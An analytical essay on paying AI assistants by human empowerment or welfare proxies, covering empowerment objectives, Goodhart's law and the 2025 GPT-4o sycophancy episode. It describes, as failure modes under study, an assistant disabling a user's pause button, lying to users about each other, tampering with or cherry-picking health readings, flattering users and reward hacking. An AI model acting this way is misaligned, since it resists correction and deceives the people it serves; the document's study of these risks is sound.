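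Suppose she is in a hallway with four rooms and always reaches the one she chooses. If she picks each room equally often, H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2. Her choice determines the room, so H(S | A) is 0 and her empowerment is 2 bits. If only one door opens, she ends up in the same room whatever she tries, so both terms and her empowerment are 0. An assistant rewarded according to her empowerment gains 2 bits by unlocking the other three doors, even if it doesn't know which room she wants.

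Her empowerment also depends on how reliable the wheelchair is. If a faulty wheelchair takes her to the chosen room 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, H(S | A) is 1.36 bits and her empowerment is 0.64 bits. If the wheelchair picks rooms at random, her empowerment is 0, even though she might end up in any of the four.

### Assisting without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of reward with the more common approach, in which an assistant infers a person's goal from her behaviour. In their small simulated world, a person heads for a goal but can't move the heavy blocks in her way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The table shows the results when four blocks surrounded the person.

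| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal, with every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximise empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrong and put a block on the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing new. Maximising empowerment avoided this, but it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, accurate list of possible goals.

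In a second test, 20 people played a computer game in which they landed a spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Calculating empowerment took too long, so the researchers simulated ten random futures from each position and gave the copilot a bonus for how widely the final positions varied. They added this to an ordinary reward for landing at the right site, which the copilot couldn't see. With the bonus, 33% of landings succeeded, compared with 17% without it. Players said the copilot made parts of the task easier, though some of the extra stability reduced their sideways control. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a landed craft has nowhere left to go and landing therefore reduces the bonus.

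Measuring the spread of random futures worked poorly in larger worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) repeated the block test with up to ten blocks, and on the harder versions the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Their own method learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's latest action, and it rewards the assistant more when knowing the action improves the prediction more. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, this method scored 91, compared with 69 for random help and 39 for a method that inferred the player's rewards. The "human" player was a model trained to imitate people.

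This version measures effective empowerment, which depends on what a person does rather than the best use she could make of her choices. If the woman always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment is 0 even with all four doors open. An assistant could then earn more reward by disrupting her habits.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and the reward that people get. Over a long enough horizon,

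√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where β is how reliably a person chooses what is best for her, e is the constant 2.718, and J is her average reward. A high E therefore guarantees at least some reward. But J is an average over every pattern of wants a person might have, with all patterns equally likely. The woman is far more likely to want a warm house than a flooded one, so the average says little about how she will fare. Because the result gives only a lower bound, her reward could also fall while E rises.

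*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To find those points, the researchers took code that people had written, used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was, and trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability was above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/4 and the next three fragments have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running product is 0.9, then 0.72, then 0.22, so the assistant learns to write two fragments and stop.

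In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a standard one 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. It also made 38% fewer suggestions, so they may have preferred it just because it interrupted less. A similar assistant could fill in the routine parts of the woman's insurance form and leave her to decide who should receive the money.

### The human-power objective

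Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone could want them, and it assumes that people always make the best use of their options. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure based on goals instead. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a revised version from explicit requirements.

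A goal here is any set of states that somebody might want, such as those in which the woman is in the kitchen at noon. The AI system calculates her chance of reaching each goal without guessing which goals she has. It uses a model of how she would behave if she had each goal, allowing for her habits, her mistakes and the social norms she follows. It then combines the chances in the steps below.

| What the step measures | Formula | Main requirements | What the designers still choose |
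|---|---|---|---|
| A person's ability to reach one goal | C = chance of reaching it, discounted for delay | Only probabilities matter, and C is zero only for unreachable goals | The simple discounted form |
| Her power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | Goals count equally, reliability is better, and power in separate areas of life adds up | ζ, which must exceed 1 |
| Everyone's power now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | People count equally, and moving power from the strong to the weak raises P | ξ, the aversion to inequality |
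| Long-term power | L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP))^ρ | Equal delays to all goals never change a ranking | γ, the discount per period, and the aversion to uneven power over time (η) and to risk (ρ) |

The formula for one person's power follows from a series of assumptions. Suppose that every goal counts equally, that unreachable goals make no difference, and that a comparison between two situations doesn't depend on a goal that is equally attainable in both. Power must then depend on a sum with one term for each goal. If reliable options are better than unreliable ones, each term must curve upwards as C rises. If delaying every goal equally can't change which situation ranks higher, each term must have the form C^ζ. Finally, power from separate choices should add up. If the woman can choose among four rooms (2 bits) and, separately, between two television channels (1 bit),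 she has eight combinations, which should count as 3 bits. Only the logarithm of the sum gives this result.

With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham suggest, four rooms that she can reach with certainty again give 2 bits, while the faulty wheelchair gives log₂(4 × 0.7²) = 0.97 bits. But this preference for reliability can reward a bad trade. Raising her chance of reaching one goal from 80% to 90% while lowering her chance of reaching another from 20% to 10% increases her measured power, even if the second goal is the one she cares about.

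For groups, the requirements produce a strong aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, P is 1 if two people have 2 bits each, but −0.09 if one has 4 bits and the other has 0. No gain to one other person who already has a bit can justify taking away someone's last bit. The aversions to risk and to uneven power over time are a cautious choice by Heitzig and Potham, since the requirements also allow neutrality, or even a preference for risk.

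The AI system then maximises L only softly. It picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power that would follow and β controls how strongly the system favours better actions. With β = 5, an action whose Q is one bit higher is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham don't want full maximisation because their measure probably omits important aspects of power, and a system that fully maximised it might sacrifice those aspects.

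Their 2025 paper tested the idea in one small gridworld. A person stood behind a locked door, and a robot could reach the key but didn't know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without any information about the person's goal. But the test involved only one person and an obvious obstacle, and the robot couldn't help her by restricting her.

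### Menus, confirmations and pauses

Heitzig and Potham's more informative results are calculations of what such a system would do in simple situations. They argue that it wouldn't overwhelm people with choices, because people make more mistakes when there are more options. Suppose the woman is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. With ζ = 2, the system would offer her nine options, and she would get what she wants only 56% of the time, compared with 77% if it offered four. In this model, the menu the system chooses always leaves her just over a 50% chance of picking what she wants, which seems low for a system that is supposed to avoid overwhelming her.

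The system's use of confirmation questions is more attractive. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time when choosing between two actions, and each step of delay discounts the result by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks once for confirmation, and starts again when she contradicts herself, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the added delay. The system would also make binding promises about how it will respond to her commands, since she can plan better when she knows what it will do.

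The assistant might not let her pause it, however. A working pause button gives her about one extra bit of power, because she can choose whether the assistant runs. But if the assistant adds d bits to her power, she loses those d bits during each pause. If p is the chance that she pauses it at any step, it will leave the button working roughly when p × d is less than 1. In a simulation where the assistant raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it allowed pauses only if p was below about 1/11. It would usually disable a button that could permanently destroy it. The more power it added, or believed it added, the more it would resist. In the off-switch game, a better-known model of this problem, uncertainty about what a person wants gives the agent a reason to defer to her. This assistant has no beliefs about what she wants, so it lacks that reason.

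Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and say it isn't clear that such refusals are undesirable, since the system refuses only when doing so increases measured human power. But people most need a pause button when the measurement is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the system might gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. To discourage dependence, they suggest making it plan as though it might break down or turn against people at any time, which would give it a reason to teach the woman to pay her own bills.

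### Death, privacy and manipulation

Plain empowerment is never negative and falls to 0 when the person dies, so the assistant can't gain from her death unless it can move to a client with more options.

Under the human-power objective, the assistant can do better if the woman dies, depending on how the months after her death are counted. Suppose ξ, η and ρ are all 1, there is almost no discounting, and she is the only person who counts. Maximising L then means minimising the sum of 2^(−I) over the months. A month with 2 bits of power adds 1/4 to the sum, and a month with none adds 1. If the sum stops at her death, living for 24 months with 2 bits of power adds 6 and dying at once adds nothing, so the assistant does better if she dies. This holds however much power she has, because every month she lives adds something. If the sum continues after her death with her power at 0, dying at once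 adds 24 over the same period, so the assistant does better if she lives.

The dead must also stay on the list of people. For two people with 2 bits each, P is 1. If one dies and is removed from the list, P rises to 2. If she stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.32. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this problem because its list is fixed, though they expect difficulties in deciding who counts in very large populations.

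Both measures give an assistant a reason to keep people alive against their wishes. Heitzig and Potham predict that their system would give a person the means of self-harm only if it expected that person not to use them. By the same logic, an assistant might tell a dying woman about her right to refuse a ventilator only if it expected her to accept one.

The main privacy advantage is that the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. But it needs to know a good deal about what she can do, which depends on her health, money and movements. Myers and colleagues list access to the person's actions as a limitation of their method. The model of her mistakes could require even more intrusive data. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating her reliability from observations, and cite a study that classified people's mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Du and colleagues also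 mention privacy as a risk for software assistants. Unless the designer includes keeping her affairs private among her possible goals, the assistant loses no reward by watching her.

The approach does better against manipulation. When the assistant lied to her that her sister found visits tiring, it gained because she stopped wanting visits. The human-power objective counts her ability to arrange a visit whether or not she wants one. The lie makes her less likely to succeed if she tries, so telling it lowers the assistant's reward.

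Other lies can still increase the assistant's reward. Heitzig and Potham warn that their system might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would stop them cooperating. Suppose the woman and her neighbour would each pay half the cost of a stairlift, but only if sure the other will too. The assistant could falsely tell each that the other has already agreed. Both then pay, and their measured power rises because both can get upstairs. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system itself predicts. This would discourage this lie, but not one about something else, such as the stairlift's safety.

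### Power for one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 random layouts of a small grid, each with a user, an assistant and a bystander. They trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

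| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander. One parked itself on the bystander's goal, and another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred goals often froze a bystander who came near the user, perhaps because this made the user's path more predictable. Those that maximised empowerment rarely had a reason to do this, since they already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Random behaviour is a somewhat odd baseline, because an assistant that shoves boxes around may itself help or hinder people. Doing nothing would be a more natural baseline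 for a real assistant.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's power in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues see no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power. With ξ = 1, an extra bit for someone who has 2 bits reduces the sum inside P by eight times as much as an extra bit for someone who has 5. This doesn't suit a personal assistant, though it may be a good principle for a public service. If the woman is fairly well off, the assistant would neglect her prescriptions to help a poorer stranger. If the formula covers only her, the assistant has no reason to leave convenient clinic appointments for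 her neighbours. A personal assistant probably needs to work for her within fixed limits on what it may do to others.

### When fewer options are better

People often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that stops couples having children. If the woman adopts an old dog, she can't easily go away for the weekend, but she may be much happier. An assistant rewarded for her empowerment would gain by talking her out of adopting the dog, even if that left her worse off, so this payoff isn't improvement-only.

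The principal may also want to limit her own options. Suppose she can spend her evenings reading, phoning a friend, watching television or playing online bingo. She often ends up playing bingo when she meant to do something else, so she asks the assistant to block the site. Blocking it cuts her options from four to three, which lowers plain empowerment from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the assistant loses reward by agreeing.

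The human-power objective can do better here because it accounts for her mistakes. If she slips into bingo on 40% of the evenings when she wants to do something else, her power without the block is log₂(3 × 0.6² + 1) = 1.06 bits. The block raises it to 1.58 bits, so the assistant favours it. But if she slips only 10% of the time, her power without the block is 1.78 bits, so the assistant opposes it. The assistant's preference changes at a slip rate of about 18%, whatever she has asked for. It would therefore have a reason to impose the block on a woman who doesn't mind the occasional lapse, and to refuse it to one who has lost $2,000 in a few evenings and badly wants to stop.

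Heitzig and Potham could reply that their system has a reason to obey her, because being able to order a block is a form of power. They predict that it would carry out even irreversible commands after asking for confirmation, since otherwise she couldn't reach the goal behind the command. This helps if the designer has listed a permanent block among her possible goals. But the block would be one goal among many, and the assistant may still give more weight to the choice she would lose on future evenings.

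Equal weights also exaggerate trivial choices. A choice among 100 breakfast cereals is worth up to 6.6 bits, while deciding whether to have an operation is worth 1. At $10 a bit, the provider would earn up to $66 for the cereals and $10 for the operation. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides outcomes into goals. If all cereals counted as one goal, the provider would earn nothing for offering a choice among them.

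The measure resists manipulation because it ignores what the principal wants, but this also means it doesn't show which of her options matter. One remedy is to weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a middle way between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance, and Du and colleagues also propose combining the two. But if the weights follow her current wishes, the assistant can gain by making her want things that are easier to get.

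None of the three accounts of welfare supports rewarding an agent solely for the principal's power to choose. Having more options may not improve her experiences or get her what she wants, and even on the objective account, control of her own affairs is only one good among several.

A more modest option is to use her power only as a limit on a payoff based on her welfare. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term power never fall below its starting level, but warn that this may be impossible. It often would be for a 78-year-old, so a better limit would compare her power with what it would have been without the assistant, and withhold the payoff if the assistant had reduced it without her agreement. She could still adopt the dog or have the bingo site blocked, since she would have agreed to any loss of power. Large or permanent losses would need the same independent confirmation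 as a refusal of treatment.

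## What goes wrong when welfare is measured by a proxy

Even if we limit how far the assistant may reduce the woman's power, its payoff still depends on a score for her welfare. In most of the examples so far, we have assumed that the score is right, but it is only a proxy, and an agent can often raise a proxy more easily than it can improve her life.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this remark to AI. The better-known version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

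### Four faults in a proxy

A proxy can leave out part of welfare even when it is measured accurately. The assistant that cancelled the woman's dance class had a payoff that depended on her falls and blood pressure, so it took away something she loved to slightly lower her risk of falling.

An omission from a proxy often does little damage until someone pushes the proxy to an extreme. Lowering a patient's systolic pressure from 160 to 145 is probably good for her, but a dose that takes it to 95 may make her faint. The usual taxonomy of Goodhart's law, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, calls this extremal Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it as a case where the relationship between proxy and goal is different at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* points out that such failures are hard to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as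 a system gets better at optimising.

Noise in welfare scores does harm when someone selects the best result. Suppose a provider tests 100 versions of its assistant on small groups of clients and keeps the one with the highest average score. The versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does the luck in each group. The winner will score about 3.5 points above average, but typically half of that will be luck. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest fault to correct, because Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount a lucky result. If one version scores 3 points above average in a tiny group where luck has a variance of 3, the provider should expect a true gain of only 0.75 points. A version that scores 2 points above average in a larger group, where luck has a variance of 1/3, has an expected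 true gain of 1.5 points and is the better choice.

The calculation works because very large errors are extremely rare in this example. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often huge errors occur. Depending on the tail, optimising the measure further may become useless for the true goal or even harm it. For example, if one of the 100 versions has a software fault that records every client's score as 5, that version will win regardless of how it affects its clients.

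A proxy may also rise and fall with welfare only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that rates AI answers and has learned to favour long ones. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Similarly, clients who reply to an assistant's daily check-in may be healthier on average, because people who are well find it easier to reply. Paying the provider for replies gives the assistant a reason to nag clients until they answer, which won't make them any healthier.

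Finally, an agent can tamper with the measurement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) reports that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test to get a better performance rating. An assistant with access to the woman's health app could similarly change a reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that the models of 2022 were too weak to use such strategies, and that its results might not hold for models that could.

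### Strong pay for the tasks that are easy to measure

Holmström and Milgrom mention the Greenville teacher in a footnote to a more general argument. Supporters of paying teachers by test results expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests cover. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the burden of that effort depends only on the total. Both predictions can be right, because higher pay for one task increases total effort and also draws effort away from the other tasks.

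Suppose the woman's provider puts in 10 units of effort a month even on a flat fee, because it wants to keep her as a client. As she asks, it spends 5 units on her health and 5 on helping her run her own life. The month's value to her in dollars is twice the smaller of these two amounts, so it is worth $10. Any effort beyond 10 units costs the provider, in dollars, half the square of the extra units. If she now adds $1 for each unit spent on health, the provider increases its effort to 11 units and spends them all on health, so the month is worth nothing to her because no effort goes to helping her run her own life.

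She could restore the balance by paying the same rate b for both tasks, but errors in either measurement then make the provider's income uncertain. If uncertainty costs the provider rb²σ²/2 for each measure, as in the earlier formula, the best rate is

b = 1/(1 + r(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where σ₁² is the variance of the error in measuring health and σ₂² is the variance for independence. With r and both variances equal to 1, b is 1/3. If the variance for independence rises to 8, b falls to 1/10, so she should pay less for health too, although she can measure it as well as before. As independence becomes impossible to measure, b approaches zero and the flat fee becomes the best contract. This is the central result of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*: a fixed wage can be optimal even when some of the agent's work is easy to measure.

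The result depends on the agent doing a reasonable job for a flat fee. An AI provider may skimp, but one that relies on renewals and recommendations has some reason not to.

The same reasoning applies to anything the agent can run down. A worker paid per item may wear out the machine because nobody measures its condition. An assistant paid for each point of a monthly score could take the woman on expensive outings until her savings are gone.

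Holmström and Milgrom also conclude that employers should give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The woman could pay one provider by results for keeping her bills in order, and pay another a flat fee for advice and company. Their model also implies that an employer should restrict outside work most when performance in the main job is hard to measure. This strengthens the case for forbidding the adviser to take commissions, because an adviser on a flat fee loses no pay by pursuing them.

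Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. According to studies that Holmström and Milgrom cite, electronics companies tend to use their own sales staff instead of outside agents where sales performance is hard to measure. This fits the theory but doesn't show that customers are better off.

### When an incomplete measure can do unlimited harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving something out of a proxy is bound to cause serious harm. To see how this can happen, suppose the woman has 10 units of resources to divide between health h and freedom f, and her welfare is ln h + ln f. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of either adds less to her welfare than the one before. The agent's payoff depends only on h.

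| Health (h) | Freedom (f) | Welfare (ln h + ln f) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If she starts with little health and plenty of freedom, the agent helps her at first. Her welfare is highest when health and freedom are both 5, and it falls to 2.20 when health is 9 and freedom is 1. It then falls without limit as the agent takes the last of her freedom for ever smaller gains in health. A trial that ended when both were 5 would make the payoff look excellent.

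The theorem covers any number of attributes, meaning separate things that the person cares about. Its conditions are roughly these:

1. The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, and increases with every attribute that it includes.
2. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources mean she can't have more of everything.
3. For every level of welfare u, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact, which here means that pushing any attribute far enough must become either impossible or worse for her than u.
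4. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
5. The agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually leaves her welfare at u or below, however low u is. This holds for every choice of included attributes and every way of weighting them. The result also requires compactness, because without it some incomplete proxies need not cause such harm. If the woman's welfare were h + f, for example, every division of the 10 units would be worth the same, and an agent that swapped freedom for health would do her no harm.

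Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, but rewards the system for only two of them. Total welfare rises at first and then falls below its starting value, whichever two the designer chooses.

The harm in practice will usually be smaller than the theorem suggests. Training stops before the proxy reaches its maximum, and the conflict between attributes may be mild, since a healthier woman can also go out more. A hard limit also helps. In the example, if the agent is never allowed to leave her with less than 2 units of freedom, her welfare can't fall below 2.77. But the limit has to cover every attribute that the proxy omits, including ones nobody thought of.

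Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in welfare, provided that the proxy values the included attributes as the person does. If she starts with 3 units of health, 5 of freedom and 2 unused, the agent can use the spare units to raise her health to 5 and her welfare from 2.71 to 3.22. It then has to stop, because it can't trade away her freedom for more health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this remedy will be hard to build, since an agent can hardly protect a long list of things that nobody has told it about.

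Their second remedy is for the principal to update the proxy repeatedly, each time rewarding whichever attributes would add most to her welfare for the resources they use. In the example, she rewards health at (2, 8), stops at (5, 5), and would reward freedom at (9, 1). The updates must be frequent. If the agent starts at (2, 8) and moves one unit a month from freedom to health, her welfare rises for the first three months. If she doesn't update the proxy for six months, the agent reaches (8, 2) and her welfare is back where it began.

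The second remedy also requires the agent not to waste resources. An agent that destroyed a great deal of freedom for a tiny gain in health would still raise the proxy, and her only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. She must also be able to change the proxy without the agent interfering.

Combining the remedies works better. At each review the principal rewards the attributes that currently matter most and least to her, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. If attributes have diminishing returns, this converges to the best state she can reach. But she has to know how much of each attribute she has and how much she values it.

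### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a small reward for a means to a goal can stop an agent from ever reaching that goal.

Their example has three states. An agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 in the state that serves as a means, and a large reward, say 100, for reaching the end. Suppose that at each step in the common state, the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the means. From there it can move to the end, which always leads back to the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 a step.

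Now suppose the designer adds a reward for progress, so that the agent gets 5 instead of −1 for each step at the means. Completing rounds earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, while staying at the means earns 5 a step. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result. Even a reward of 1 for the means would cause this. According to Marklund and colleagues, this failure is likely when the agent can't reach the end often and can easily return to a means that is worth little in itself.

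Designers can make this mistake unknowingly. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A system that learns from her choices may treat vegetables as good in themselves and serve them more often, even if she would prefer a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can make this error. If people choose between single steps according to where each will lead, the method treats the expected future benefit of each state as an immediate reward.

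Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to cross a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned its reward from human feedback climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces something that makes her want to wash her hands and waits before doing so, first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. The AI learns from professional transcripts that a short wait is a good result. The rewards end when the patient recovers and leaves, so the AI gets the most reward by having her wait one minute again and again. The theorem about small rewards applies only to the three-state example, not to this one.

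One remedy is to change what the system assumes about people's choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that Van Roy and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores each short history by the rewards along the way plus the expected future value of the state where it ends, and estimates both from people's choices. In principle, this separates a person's tastes from their plans. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example, confusing the two even slightly ruins the result.

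A simpler remedy is to pay the therapist's provider for every month that a former patient stays well, so that the provider keeps earning after the patient recovers. Rewards for progress can also be harmless if they count only changes, as in the earlier rule about bicycles, because a patient who keeps repeating one-minute waits makes no further progress and so earns the provider nothing more.

### The measures available for a person

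| Measure | What it leaves out | How an agent could raise it without helping her |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, such as hours of use | Whether the time was well spent | Make her worry, so that she keeps checking |
| Ratings after each conversation | Later effects, and mistakes she never discovers | Flatter her, or ask for a rating just after good news |
| Life satisfaction, in her own words or on a scale | Losses she has got used to, and whether the agent caused any change | Lower her expectations |
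| Health records | Loneliness, freedom and most of her wishes | Choose the best readings, or put off tests that might find something |
| Her view some time later | Anything she has forgotten or never knew | Argue with her until she agrees |

Companies use engagement as a proxy for wellbeing because it is easier to measure. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* observes that time spent on a site is easy to record, while a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship depends on a person's whole life, of which one app records very little. Companies therefore measure wellbeing less often, and it has less influence on what they build.

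Ratings are more informative, since a bad one usually means something went wrong. But people don't always prefer what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of preferring flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. Training on such ratings led the simulated therapy chatbot to encourage drug use.

A question about life satisfaction covers more, including friendship and freedom. But an assistant is only a small part of anyone's life, so its effect on the answers is likely to be small. Suppose it adds 0.2 points to answers that otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 400 clients with the assistant and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The answers could therefore help to judge how a provider's clients do on average, but they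 would be mostly noise as a basis for one client's monthly fee.

Health records are more precise, but an agent can still exploit the noise in them. If single blood pressure readings have a random error of 8 points, taking three and submitting the lowest makes a patient's pressure look almost 7 points better on average. That is nearly half of the improvement from 160 to 145 in the earlier example, without any treatment.

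Asking her later seems most promising, because it gives consequences time to appear. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes recommendation systems that ask users a few days afterwards whether something was worth their time, and combine the answers with other data and occasional longer interviews. Forethought describes the note as rough, and acknowledges that people may be poor judges of what helped them, that frequent questions are annoying, and that building a good system may require data that can't be collected without one. The interviewer should also be independent of the assistant, which might otherwise talk the woman into agreeing, as it did over the bicycle shop.

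### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training the model without the new signal, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to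 focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its standard tests looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between models and how much they used it. But the update had trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind, so good ratings could show only that the training had worked, not that the answers were better for anyone. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data and released the update.

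The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is an impression.

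### Tests of assistants for wellbeing

Researchers have started to build tests for whether assistants support a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, review several. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) consists largely of single questions and answers. MoReBench (2025) uses experts' marking schemes to grade how a model reasons about moral problems under five ethical theories. In 2026, Haas and others proposed also checking whether a model changes its moral judgement to please the user, and keeping some test questions secret so that the model can't memorise the answers.

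These tests can show that a model gives sensible advice, but not that anyone's life improved, because nobody in them has to live with the result. The woman's assistant could give an excellent answer about the value of independence and still pay every bill before she sees it. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test would be optimising another proxy, and might get a model that talks wisely about flourishing without helping anyone flourish.

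Laukkonen and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Some researchers already track users' mood and loneliness, but the review argues that we also need to know whether people become more independent, skilled and resilient. Since such studies are slow, it suggests looking for early signs, such as whether a person who completes a task with an assistant's help also learns to do it alone. A tester could check whether the woman can pay the gas bill herself six months later. This would expose an assistant that made her dependent. But paying the assistant based on this test would encourage it to teach only easy tasks, and the woman may not want to learn how to pay the gas bill.

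### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main fault it addresses | What the agent can still exploit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Omissions | Anything they all leave out, or bad weights | OpenAI used several signals and still got a sycophantic model |
| Weaker optimisation | Harm at the extremes | The same faults, more slowly | Theory, and experiments on language models |
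| Caps | Too much of one thing | Anything below the cap | In use in ACCESS, which began only in July 2026 |
| Hidden audits | Tampering and flattery | Whatever auditors can't see | OpenAI's testers noticed a problem, but this wasn't a controlled test |
| Revision by the principal | Omissions that she notices later | Delays, and her trust in the agent | A proof under strong assumptions |

Adding measures helps only if the payoff combines them sensibly. In the example with 10 units of resources, suppose the agent earns 2h + f. The proxy now includes everything the woman cares about, but the agent still does best by turning all her freedom into health. If its pay instead depends on the lower of h and f, it chooses h = 5 and f = 5. ACCESS similarly requires patients to meet all their targets. However, one badly measured part can then determine the whole payment.

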